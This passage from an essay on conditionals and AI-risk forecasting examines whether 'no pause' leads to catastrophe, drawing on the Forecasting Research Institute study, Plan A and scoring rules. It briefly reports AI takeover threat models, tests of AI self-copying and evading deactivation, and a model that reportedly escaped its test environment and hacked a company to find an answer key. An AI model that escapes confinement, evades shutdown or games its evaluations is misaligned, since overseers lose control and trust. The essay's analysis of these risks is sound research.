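The title's antecedent is that somebody builds such an AI, which differs from there being no pause. Companies might never pause and still fail to build it, or they might pause and build it later. But someone who thinks only a halt will stop them can treat the two antecedents as nearly equivalent.

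Critics reject the book's title in different ways. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that some examples don't quite make sense and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises. These are objections to their grounds for the title, and could be fair even if it is true. Kraus (2025) states his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Anyone who thinks those questions are unsettled should be unsure that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and just as hesitant to say that some people will survive.

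A few people come close to asserting the opposite conditional. In a 2026 forum thread, *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one commenter puts doom at no more than 10% given AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). A second commenter puts the chance that anyone will create AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The second commenter disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the antecedent, at least for the next decade, and could accept their title without worrying much.

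The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, treats the truth of the book's claim as the only question that matters. But suppose governments ban the technology and nobody ever builds it. On the material reading, the book's title would then be true, and so would "If anyone builds it, nobody dies". On the three-valued theory, neither would be true or false. A reader deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how likely everyone is to die if somebody builds it, and can estimate that without first settling on a theory of "if".

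Yudkowsky and Soares are not in a stand-off with these reviewers. They published their reasons, and the reviewers read them and were not persuaded. Combining the book's arguments with the reviewers' objections also gives no one a new reason to think that nobody will build the AI.

### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

Some forecasters now give different figures for different policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario for a policy it calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and each can check that the other complies. The announcement, *AI 2040*, puts the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in 2040 with the deal and 2030 without it.

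Kokotajlo discussed the risks later that month in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors think something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us under the present race between companies and countries.

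The researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives a wider range in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation, with about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. In the plans between these, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, a company uses its lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

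An overall forecast can hide a much higher conditional one. The campaign group PauseAI's list of published estimates includes one of 40% from its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of those 60 percentage points are cases with a pause, and that no catastrophe happens in any case with a pause. The other 50 points then include all 40 points of catastrophe, so the risk without a pause is 80%. Someone who thinks a pause is impossible might also give an overall forecast of 40%, and the two would seem to agree even though the second person's forecast without a pause is only 40%.

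Kokotajlo favours a slowdown, but he also describes how one could make things worse. The world would keep building data centres during a deal. If the deal then collapsed, companies would resume racing with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and would move faster than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A therefore requires that the other side be able to destroy data centres built after the deal. His main objection to shutting down all AI development, which some people prefer, is that a shutdown probably wouldn't last.

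In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, sets out further dangers of going too slowly. Arms agreements tend to fail in the end. Russia and the United States kept theirs for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over a decade. Training also gets cheaper, so a deal that relies on watching large data centres would eventually stop working. Meanwhile, the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might reduce, would continue.

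Someone persuaded by these arguments could think a catastrophe is likely with or without a pause. "If there is a pause, AI will cause a catastrophe" doesn't conflict with "If there is no pause, AI will cause a catastrophe", because the antecedents differ. So people who disagree about whether to pause may agree completely about what will happen without one.

### The Institute's experiment

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the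 project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in which one person from each group had to summarise the other's views.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they stayed so far apart.

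Some of the changes in forecasts had little to do with the other group. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt now seemed more likely. This participant need not have changed any view about what would happen without one, because the overall risk falls when a helpful pause becomes more likely.

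The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. One question was whether enforced international agreements would stop or pause AI capabilities research for at least six months.

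| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Such a pause happens by 2030 | 3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it does | 0.09% | 9% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 0.10% | 21.75% |

These figures are rough because participants spent about ten minutes on the question, each group had only eleven people, and the medians in different rows may come from different people. But they are the closest thing here to a measured answer to "if there is no pause, will AI cause a catastrophe?"

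The concerned group's probability of an AI catastrophe is more than 200 times the sceptics' if there is no pause and 100 times as high if there is one. So the groups don't mainly disagree about pausing. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer to a question, as a percentage of what they could expect to learn from finding out whether AI caused a catastrophe. For the pause question, the median was 0.27% in the concerned group and practically zero among the sceptics.

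One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups don't meet the fourth condition. Both thought a pause very unlikely, and little in the arguments they exchanged would lead anyone who heard both sides to expect one.

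The Institute has since surveyed experts about AI progress more generally, and one question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. Agreement about progress would not by itself settle the dispute over catastrophe. In 2023 both groups already thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

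### Different definitions

The gap between the groups depends a great deal on what counts as a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues counted human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. They also asked about less extreme outcomes.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
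| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups nearly agree in the last row. The sceptics think serious harm from AI is quite likely but will probably come much later. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group.

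An AI that took control of the world and kept people alive in comfort would not cause an existential catastrophe by this definition, but it would count as a takeover in Greenblatt's estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. That reader could report 4% or 20% depending on the wording of the question. In an earlier tournament run by the Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction.

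Some questions also set no deadline for the catastrophe. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* lists the tournament's figures alongside the 10% from a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, published in 2026. The survey's figure has no deadline, so Globaia could not convert it into a yearly risk as it did the others.

"Pause" is just as unclear. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo says Plan A is a pause in some senses and very much not in others. Under the plan, development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment, and stops again later in the 2030s when AI reaches the limit of what people can control. Otherwise development continues, and the economy may double every year.

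Under the Institute's definition, the six-month stop in 2029 might count as a pause. Someone who wants a ban on all new models would say Plan A contains no real pause. Kokotajlo's 15% is then conditional on a pause under the first definition and on no pause under the second. The plans' names are also misleading. In Greenblatt's Plan D, a small safety team works inside a company, whereas in *AI 2040* the D stands for "do nothing" or "default".

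The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects such details to get lost. He predicts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that most people who argue about the plan won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences.

Two people who use different definitions are not in a stand-off. Their conditionals use the same words but differ in antecedent or consequent, so they may not conflict. Explaining what they mean may remove the apparent conflict without giving either person a reason to expect a pause.

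### Different readings of "if"

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of a catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". They acknowledge that people could take this in two ways, which correspond to the causal and evidential readings. Judging from the discussions, they think most participants took it evidentially. In their example, new regulation might make AI safer, but its passage might also be a sign that something alarming had happened. A forecaster could therefore become more worried on learning of the regulation without thinking it harmful.

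For example, when asked about a year in which the economy grew by more than 15%, one concerned participant reasoned that AGI would then exist and that humanity would have survived the year. The participant lowered their forecast of catastrophe to about 25% because such growth would be evidence of survival, not because growth itself would make people safer.

When a pause is unlikely, the choice of reading can't make much difference to a forecast about what happens without one. Let p be the probability of a pause and e the evidential answer. If something unrelated to the danger ruled out a pause, this would change nothing in the cases where there was no pause anyway. Those cases contribute (1 − p)e to the causal answer. In the remaining cases, blocking the pause might always lead to a catastrophe, or never, or sometimes. So

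(1 − p)e ≤ causal answer ≤ (1 − p)e + p.

For a sceptic with the median answers, p is 3% and e is 0.10%, so the causal answer is between about 0.1% and 3.1%. For a concerned participant with the median answers, it is between about 20.7% and 25.7%. Even if the two had misread each other's "if" in the worst way, they would still be more than 17 percentage points apart.

The calculation covers only pauses before 2030. A sceptic might also expect governments to halt AI in 2050 if it became dangerous, which would help keep the 0.10% low, while the concerned participant might be thinking of a world that never pauses. To rule out this difference, the question would have to be conditional on no pause before 2100.

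The choice of reading matters far more for a forecast about an unlikely policy. Suppose Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and a catastrophe is 15% likely if it does. By the same reasoning, we can conclude only that the risk would be between 3% and 83% if somebody imposed Plan A regardless of the circumstances. Governments that chose Plan A would probably be unusually worried and cooperative, and governments pushed into it might run it badly. So a campaigner can't work out from the 15% alone how much safer the world would be if she persuaded a reluctant president to adopt the plan. The same caution applies to Greenblatt's 7% and 75%, because his plans differ in how much political will they require.

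### The same evidence, weighed differently

The discussion of *AI 2040* contains one of the clearest pairs of opposed forecasts. A commenter puts the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the research community keeps advancing roughly as it has so far. The commenter isn't reassured by Plan A, because they think regulating research while letting it continue does little to lower the risk. Kokotajlo, who puts the risk at 15%, expects Plan A to avoid a total catastrophe if governments adopt it.

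They differ about where the danger lies. The commenter, who admits to only skimming the scenario, expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, where data centre inspectors wouldn't notice it. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow research on algorithms, and that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

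This is an ordinary disagreement about computer science. If such a method is within reach, Plan A is more dangerous than Kokotajlo thinks, but that isn't evidence against governments adopting Plan A. Pooling their arguments therefore leaves the antecedent about as likely as before. Both also argue from public information.

The two groups in the Institute's study also weighed the same evidence differently. One question asked what they would forecast if, by 2030, there were a way, in principle, to make AI do what people want, and most people who had thought carefully about it agreed it should work. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. In each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

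Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both generalisations have some truth in them, so it is hard to say that either group relied on an error, and they may meet the first condition, as Zack and Jack did. But they fail the second once they have shared their evidence, because their remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give it.

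New evidence can help, but perhaps not much. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, though there have been recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Kokotajlo cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company while looking for an answer key. In 2023 the median sceptic said they would put the risk at 1% if AI were found to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That is ten times their original figure, but the concerned group would still put the risk at 25%.

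Axios also quotes the remark that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". If so, forecasters may have no definite evidence to pool. Zack could tell Jack exactly why he expected Pete to win, but someone whose 80% is mostly a feeling can share only the number.

### Private evidence

A real stand-off between forecasters would require each to know something the other doesn't. Secrecy at AI companies creates plenty of opportunities for this. Kokotajlo complains that the companies keep their research secret to stay competitive and protect their public image, and Plan A would make them publish it.

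Omar has seen the test results, and Ruth knows how her government decides. They meet all four conditions if that government always pauses when there is danger. An engineer at an AI company and a government official could be in the same position. None of the published disputes described here has this structure.

The closest thing to a stand-off is the dispute over how well society will respond to danger, which Rosenberg and colleagues list among the main sources of disagreement. One sceptic said that AI experts underestimate the likely guardrails. Someone who trusts those guardrails has a reason like Ruth's to find the absence of a pause reassuring. But the concerned participants heard this argument and rejected it, and several of them thought that competition would make the companies reckless. The two groups disagree about how companies and governments behave, and at least one of them is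 wrong about that. Jack, by contrast, does not dispute Zack's belief that Pete knew both hands.

Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Players acting as presidents often let the race go on until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then agreed to shut everything down, usually too late. Their choices are weak evidence about real presidents. But if real governments behaved the same way, someone like Ruth would be wrong to take the absence of a pause as a sign of safety, because the government might just not have reacted yet.

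## What could settle the dispute

Suppose the forecasters who gave 80% and 5% have agreed on their definitions and shared their evidence but still disagree. If there is no pause, they will see whether a catastrophe follows. If there is a pause, they won't see what would have happened without one, and it is much less clear what could show that either was right.

### If there is no pause

An outcome favours the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

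| Outcome without a pause | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 for the first |
| No catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.75 to 1 for the second |

An onlooker should multiply this ratio by her prior odds. If she trusted the two forecasts equally, she should be about 94% confident in the first rather than the second after a catastrophe, and about 83% confident in the second if there is no catastrophe. If she had trusted the second forecaster 20 times as much as the first, she would still slightly favour the second after a catastrophe, by 20 to 16.

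Neither outcome proves a probability right, since things with a 5% probability happen one time in 20. The ratios also compare only these two forecasts. After a catastrophe, the ratio would favor someone who had said 100% on a hunch over the first forecaster by 1.25 to 1. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how many of the days she gave an 80% chance of rain were wet, but there will be only one history without a pause.

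Settling the dispute may also take decades. If the forecasts run to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence, and how weak depends on when each person expected the danger. If each put half of the risk in the first ten years, the chance of getting through those years safely was 60% on her forecast and 97.5% on his, so a safe decade favours his forecast by about 1.6 to 1. If both had put all the risk later, it would favour neither.

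A catastrophe might leave no survivors. Nobody could then collect on a bet that it would happen, so the first forecaster has no reason to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. Scoring forecasts has the same problem, because a forecaster who receives a score only if people survive will do best by reporting 0%, whatever she believes.

The second forecaster could instead pay her a dollar now. She would return the dollar if there is a pause, and repay it with a premium if there is neither a pause nor a catastrophe. Ignoring interest, she should agree to repay up to $5, since she expects to repay it only one time in five, and he should accept anything above about $1.05. This bet works only if she can enjoy the money before the catastrophe and he can trust her to repay it.

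### If there is a pause

De Finetti, who proposed the three-valued theory, also analysed conditional bets, such as the ticket that pays $1 for a catastrophe without a pause and gives a refund if there is a pause. Because of the refund, the fair price equals the buyer's conditional credence. At 80 cents, the ticket is equivalent to two ordinary tickets, one paying $1 if there is a catastrophe without a pause and the other paying 80 cents if there is a pause. If the first forecaster thinks a pause is 50% likely, she should value each of these at 40 cents. If she thinks a pause is 90% likely, she should value them at 8 cents and 72 cents. The total is 80 cents either way. Égré and colleagues instead define the probability of a conditional by the fair odds on it. Odds that multiply a winner's stake by 1.25 correspond to 80%, and odds that multiply it by 20 correspond to 5%.

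Organisers who don't want to run a betting market can score the forecasts instead. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which we can treat as a penalty equal to the square of the error. If there is a catastrophe, the forecast of 80% is wrong by 0.2 and receives a penalty of 0.04. If there isn't, it is wrong by 0.8 and receives 0.64. For someone who believes p and reports f, the average penalty is

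(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the first is zero only if she reports p. The first forecaster therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 if she honestly reports 80%, and 0.20 if she lowers it to 60%.

A forecast conditional on no pause is scored only if no pause happens, which multiplies every expected penalty by the probability of no pause. Honest forecasts still have the lowest expected penalty as long as that probability doesn't depend on the forecast, but the forecaster has less reason to take care. If a pause is 90% likely, reporting 60% when she believes 80% raises her expected penalty by only 0.004.

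After a pause, the bettors get their stakes back and the organisers record no score. These rules are fair to both sides, but they do not settle the forecasters' disagreement.

### When a forecast affects the decision

People ask for forecasts about AI partly to decide whether to pause, so a conditional forecast may affect whether its own antecedent comes true. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, begin with a case where this favours conditional forecasts over plain ones. Suppose there will be many Covid cases unless policymakers impose social distancing, which always prevents them. The policymakers impose it whenever a forecaster puts the probability of many cases above 50%. Every plain forecast will then be wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing and a lower one doesn't. But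 the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

A warning of an AI catastrophe could defeat itself in the same way by causing a pause, but a forecast of what would happen without a pause would not. This advantage depends on the forecast affecting the outcome only through the decision whether to pause. If a frightening forecast also made AI companies more careful, it would change the risk even without a pause.

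Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker chooses between two options, one with a 50% chance of a good result and the other with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports this honestly, she picks the first option, and his average Brier penalty is 0.25. If he falsely reports 20% for the first option, she picks the second, so nobody ever tests the false report. His average penalty then falls to about 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

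Even the starting level of the score matters for a forecast about a pause. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk without a pause is 30%.

- If the organisers charge her the Brier penalty and a pause cancels it, she would like there to be a pause. If the government pauses whenever the forecast is above 40%, she can report 41% and avoid any penalty.
- If they instead pay her a dollar minus the penalty, and nothing if there is a pause, she would like there not to be one. If the government pauses above 25%, she can report 24% and expect about 79 cents instead of nothing.

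With the government involved, one of these schemes encourages her to exaggerate the danger and the other encourages her to play it down, although both would otherwise give her the same reason to be honest.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general. One alternative is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the forecaster gains nothing by misleading her. But any forecast that leads to the best decision earns the same payment, so this may not distinguish a forecaster who honestly reports 80% from one who carelessly reports 60%. Another method corrects each score for how hard the outcome was to predict. The estimators for this method need at least two results for each option, but the world will not get several independent tries at a global pause.

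In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the same incentive in a market. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time, and the market currently puts A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If he says so, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because he improved only the forecast about A, who wasn't hired. He can earn more by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

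Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide each score by that chance. If the government has a 1% chance of going without a pause, the organisers multiply the score for that option by 100. The small chance and the large score cancel out, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is strictly the best strategy in such a market only if every option has some chance of being chosen. As the smallest chance approaches zero, though, the organisers' possible losses grow without limit. Like Hanson's dice, the lottery would also sometimes cancel a pause that the government thought necessary.

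Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids the lottery by scoring two forecasters against each other. Each receives his own score minus the other's, so neither gains when the decision-maker picks an option that is easier to predict. In one version, the decision-maker acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose the true risk without a pause is 30%, which the government would accept, but both forecasters say 45% and it pauses. If either had truthfully said 30%, the government would have gone ahead, and that forecaster would have outscored the other by 0.0225 on average, the square of the other's error of 0.15.

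Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option and both forecasters are honest about it, though they have only a weak incentive to be honest about the options she doesn't take. The basic proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two forecasters who say 80% and 5% don't both know them, and a government that always acted on the more favourable forecast would ignore the 80% forecaster's warning. So Hudson's scheme is better suited to keeping well-informed forecasters honest than to finding out which of two sincere forecasters is right.

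Chen and colleagues also assume that the experts have no preference about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who do. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have unusually strong preferences. An employee of an AI company may lose a lot of money in a pause, and someone who expects to die without a pause has more at stake in the decision than in any score.

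### Is there still a fact after a pause?

The forecasters may go on arguing even if the organisers have cancelled the bets. One says that there would have been a catastrophe without the pause, and the other says there wouldn't. Theories of conditionals suggest four answers to the question of what fact, if any, they are arguing about.

The simplest answer is that no fact settles the dispute if the antecedent is false. On Quine's view of conditional assertion, it is then as though nobody had said anything. Yet people look for evidence even after the antecedent has turned out false. In an example from Edgington, someone says that if you touch a wire you will get a shock. You don't touch it. The speaker then tests the circuit and either says that you would have got a shock or admits that the power was off and she was wrong. Tests on the AI systems during a pause could serve the same purpose.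 Someone who thinks no fact settles the dispute can accept that the tests are relevant to what we should think, but deny that they reveal whether a further conditional proposition was true.

On Stalnaker's theory, whether the conditional is true depends on what happens in the nearest world without a pause. For "would" conditionals, David Lewis's standard method gives the causal reading. It considers worlds that match ours until shortly before the antecedent, diverge in some inconspicuous way, and then follow our laws of nature. Here the divergence might be one changed vote in a legislature, with the AI systems left as they were.

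But there are many ways to change a vote, and many ways events could go afterwards. Lewis counts a conditional as true only if its consequent is true in all of the nearest worlds where its antecedent is true. Edgington objects with the example of a dog that nearly always bites strangers who approach. If you stay away, it is very likely that you would have been bitten if you had approached, but Lewis's rule makes this conditional false, since the dog doesn't bite in some of the nearest worlds. Bennett considered counting a conditional as true if its consequent holds in almost all of the nearest worlds. Edgington replies that if the threshold is 99%, we would have to call a conditional definitely false when we think it 90% likely.

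Stalnaker himself says that a conditional is indeterminate when its consequent is true in some of the worlds tied for nearest and false in others. This doesn't make every conditional with a false antecedent indeterminate. If the AI systems couldn't have caused a catastrophe however events had gone, it is false that they would have. Edgington objects that a huge number of ordinary conditionals become indeterminate, and that this verdict tells us very little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone picks a ball from a bag in which 90% of the red balls have a black spot. It is more useful to hear that a red ball is 90% likely to have a spot than that the matter is indeterminate.

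The fourth answer, which Edgington favours, is that the forecasters were trying to estimate an objective chance. While it is still open whether there will be a pause, there may be a definite chance of catastrophe given no pause. After a pause, we can still ask what that chance was. Suppose investigators work out everything relevant about the systems and find one of three things.

| Without the pause, a catastrophe would have followed in | No fact | One nearest world | Indeterminate if worlds tie | Chance |
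|---|---|---|---|---|
| every way events might have gone | neither true nor false | true | true | 100% |
| 70% of the ways, all equally likely | neither true nor false | true or false, but no one can tell which | indeterminate | 70% |
| none of the ways | neither true nor false | false | false | 0% |

In the middle row, 80% is a better forecast than 5% only according to the last column. That doesn't imply there is a fact about whether the catastrophe would have happened, because a 70% chance is a fact about how things stood before the decision. Edgington asks whether even God could know that you would have picked a spotted ball if you had picked a red one, and she thinks there is no such fact.

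This also explains why Edgington thinks many stand-offs about the past have no right answer. Suppose two people know that X, Y or Z committed a crime. One learns that Y didn't do it and concludes that if X didn't, Z did. The other learns that Z didn't do it and concludes that if X didn't, Y did. In fact X did it, so the chance that X didn't is now zero, and the chance that Y did it given that X didn't is undefined. Edgington says there is "nothing objective to aim at". It is like asking for the chance that a red ball from a bag has spots when the bag contains no red balls.

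### Which chance?

The chance that Pete wins if he calls changes over time. Before the deal, nobody's cards are fixed, and Pete will call only if he turns out to have the better hand, so the chance that he wins if he calls is 100%, as Zack would say. After the deal, Pete holds the losing hand. If there is still a small chance that he will blunder and call, the chance that he loses if he calls is 100%, as Jack would say. If there is no chance of a blunder, there is no longer any conditional chance.

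The pause model works the same way. Suppose it is a matter of chance whether a company's new systems will turn out dangerous, and the government is 90% reliable. The chance of catastrophe given no pause is Ruth's 10% before the company builds the systems, and Omar's 100% once it has built dangerous ones. Edgington normally uses the chance shortly before the antecedent would have come true, which here is Omar's figure. So if the systems are already built, an 80% forecast may mean that the forecaster is 80% confident that the chance is 100%, and later tests could show whether it is.

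Events after the decision can matter too. In another of Edgington's examples, a traveller's car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane she would be halfway to Paris. He has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. Nobody could have predicted the crash, and it would have happened even with her on board. Edgington concludes that we should start with the earlier chance and then take into account any later facts that affect the consequent but don't depend on the antecedent.

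The addition matters because of a well-known coin example. You bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and it lands tails. Most people would say that if you had bet on tails you would have won, although the chance was only 50% when you placed the bet. Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, explains that such cases appear to refute the simple view that the earlier chance alone gives the right credence. *morgenbesser cases* defends the suppositional view in a different way, arguing that the usual judgment about the coin comes from a habit of thinking deterministically. Edgington keeps the judgments we make in hindsight because we use them to find things out. A friend surprised to see the traveller alive can reason that the traveller must have missed the plane, because if she had caught it she would be dead.

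Suppose that a month after a pause begins, an unforeseeable solar storm destroys the data centres that the dangerous systems would have needed. If the storm would have come even without the pause, and before those systems could cause a catastrophe, then there would have been no catastrophe without the pause. The second forecaster's 5% then looks very good, although he knew nothing about the storm.

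### Does hindsight show that Zack was wrong?

"If Pete had called, he would have lost" seems to vindicate Jack, who was right about the result of calling. But Zack can also accept it without admitting a mistake, because his note was about what a call would have been evidence of.

Edgington distinguishes "it was very probable" from "I thought it was very probable", which is what people say when they no longer endorse their earlier confidence. An investor who has lost her money to a swindler will say only that she *thought* she would probably make a fortune. Once Zack has seen Pete's cards, he too should say only that he thought Pete would win if he called. But unlike the investor, Zack was not wrong about the person he was relying on.

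The plane case shows that a prediction can also seem right in hindsight even though it was unreasonable. If somebody had told the traveller, for no good reason, that she would be killed if she caught the plane, Edgington thinks we would be inclined to say that this person was right. We still wouldn't conclude that the prediction had been reasonable. So the fact that Jack seems right in hindsight can't by itself show that his note was better founded than Zack's. In the evenly balanced cases, such as the coin, hindsight gives us no reason to favour either side.

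### Stand-offs with "would"

A pause may not even turn a stand-off into an ordinary disagreement. It would if people who switched to "would" always discussed the same chance, but Edgington and Swanson both think that stand-offs can persist after the switch.

Edgington argues that nearly any acceptable indicative can become a "would" conditional in a suitable context. In her example, the organiser of a treasure hunt tells one player that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. The player sends her partner to the garden, searches the attic herself and finds the treasure. When her partner asks why she sent him to the garden, she says that if the treasure hadn't been in the attic, it would have been in the garden. We can turn this into a stand-off. Suppose the organiser told another pair that the treasure was in the attic or the shed. They could explain their search by saying that if it hadn't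 been in the attic, it would have been in the shed. Both hints were true, and neither pair has a false belief about the treasure.

Swanson also describes a version of his London example about the past, in which a year goes by and nobody takes the trip. Al says he wishes they had gone, and that if Dawn hadn't been the sister with them, Eve would have been. Bert says it would have been Fran. Swanson credits Edgington with the basic set-up, in which two people see different parts of the same evidence. Unlike Edgington's earlier case, Swanson's doesn't need the assumption that "if Jones had, he would have" expresses later what "if Jones does, he will" expressed before.

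Morton (1997), in *Can Edgington Gibbard Counterfactuals?*, criticises Edgington's attempt to extend Gibbard's problem to "would" conditionals. Edgington's plane example gives a reason to doubt the assumption that Swanson identifies. Before the flight, it was very unlikely that the traveller would be killed if she caught the plane, but afterwards it was true that she would have been killed if she had caught it. Williams also has a reason to resist, since his explanation of stand-offs covers only indicatives.

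One can also doubt that the examples are about what would have happened. If Al and Bert asked their parents who their second choice was and the answer was Eve, Bert would probably stop saying it would have been Fran, even though he had overheard the conversation correctly. Likewise, the organiser of the treasure hunt might say that she nearly used the shed. In both cases the speakers seem to be reporting what their evidence left open. Swanson can reply that this is his point, since it shows that a speaker can use "would" the way Zack used "did".

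Suppose a pause takes place, and Ruth then says there would have been no catastrophe without it. If she means only that she would have taken the absence of a pause as a sign of safety, she and Omar may still be in a stand-off. If she means that the systems would have done no harm if the pause had been blocked, she is talking about the same thing as Omar, and his test results show that she is wrong.

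### What people can investigate beforehand

Researchers can study how dangerous the systems are and how governments respond to danger before either outcome occurs. In Ruth's model, these two inquiries affect different numbers. She initially thinks danger is 50% likely and expects the government to pause in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones.

| What she learns | Evidential answer | Causal answer |
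|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 50% |
| Tests make danger 80% likely | 31% | 80% |
| The government pauses in only 50% of dangerous cases | 36% | 50% |
| Both | 69% | 80% |

Tests of the systems change both answers, but evidence about the government doesn't change the causal answer, because that answer is already based on the assumption that something has blocked the pause.

The 80% and 5% forecasters can check whether they disagree about the systems or only about governments. They might agree that the systems are 80% likely to be dangerous. If the first forecaster thinks a pause is equally likely whether the systems are dangerous or safe, her evidential answer is 80%. If the second thinks the government will pause in 98.8% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, his is about 5%. Both would still give a causal answer of 80%, the risk if something unrelated to the danger blocked a pause,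 and more tests of the systems would do little to explain their disagreement. If their causal answers are also far apart, they disagree about the systems.

To learn about the systems, evaluators can run tests like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about self-copying and evading shutdown. To learn about governments, researchers need to look at earlier warnings and check whether officials saw the evidence, how long they took to act, and how often they acted on a false alarm.

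Such a record would have to be long to support a forecast as low as 5%. Suppose a government has faced five real dangers and acted in time on all of them. A government that is 98.8% reliable would do this about 94% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable would do it about 59% of the time, so the record favours the higher reliability by only 1.6 to 1. But if danger is 80% likely, lowering the reliability from 98.8% to 90% raises the evidential answer from 5% to 31%.
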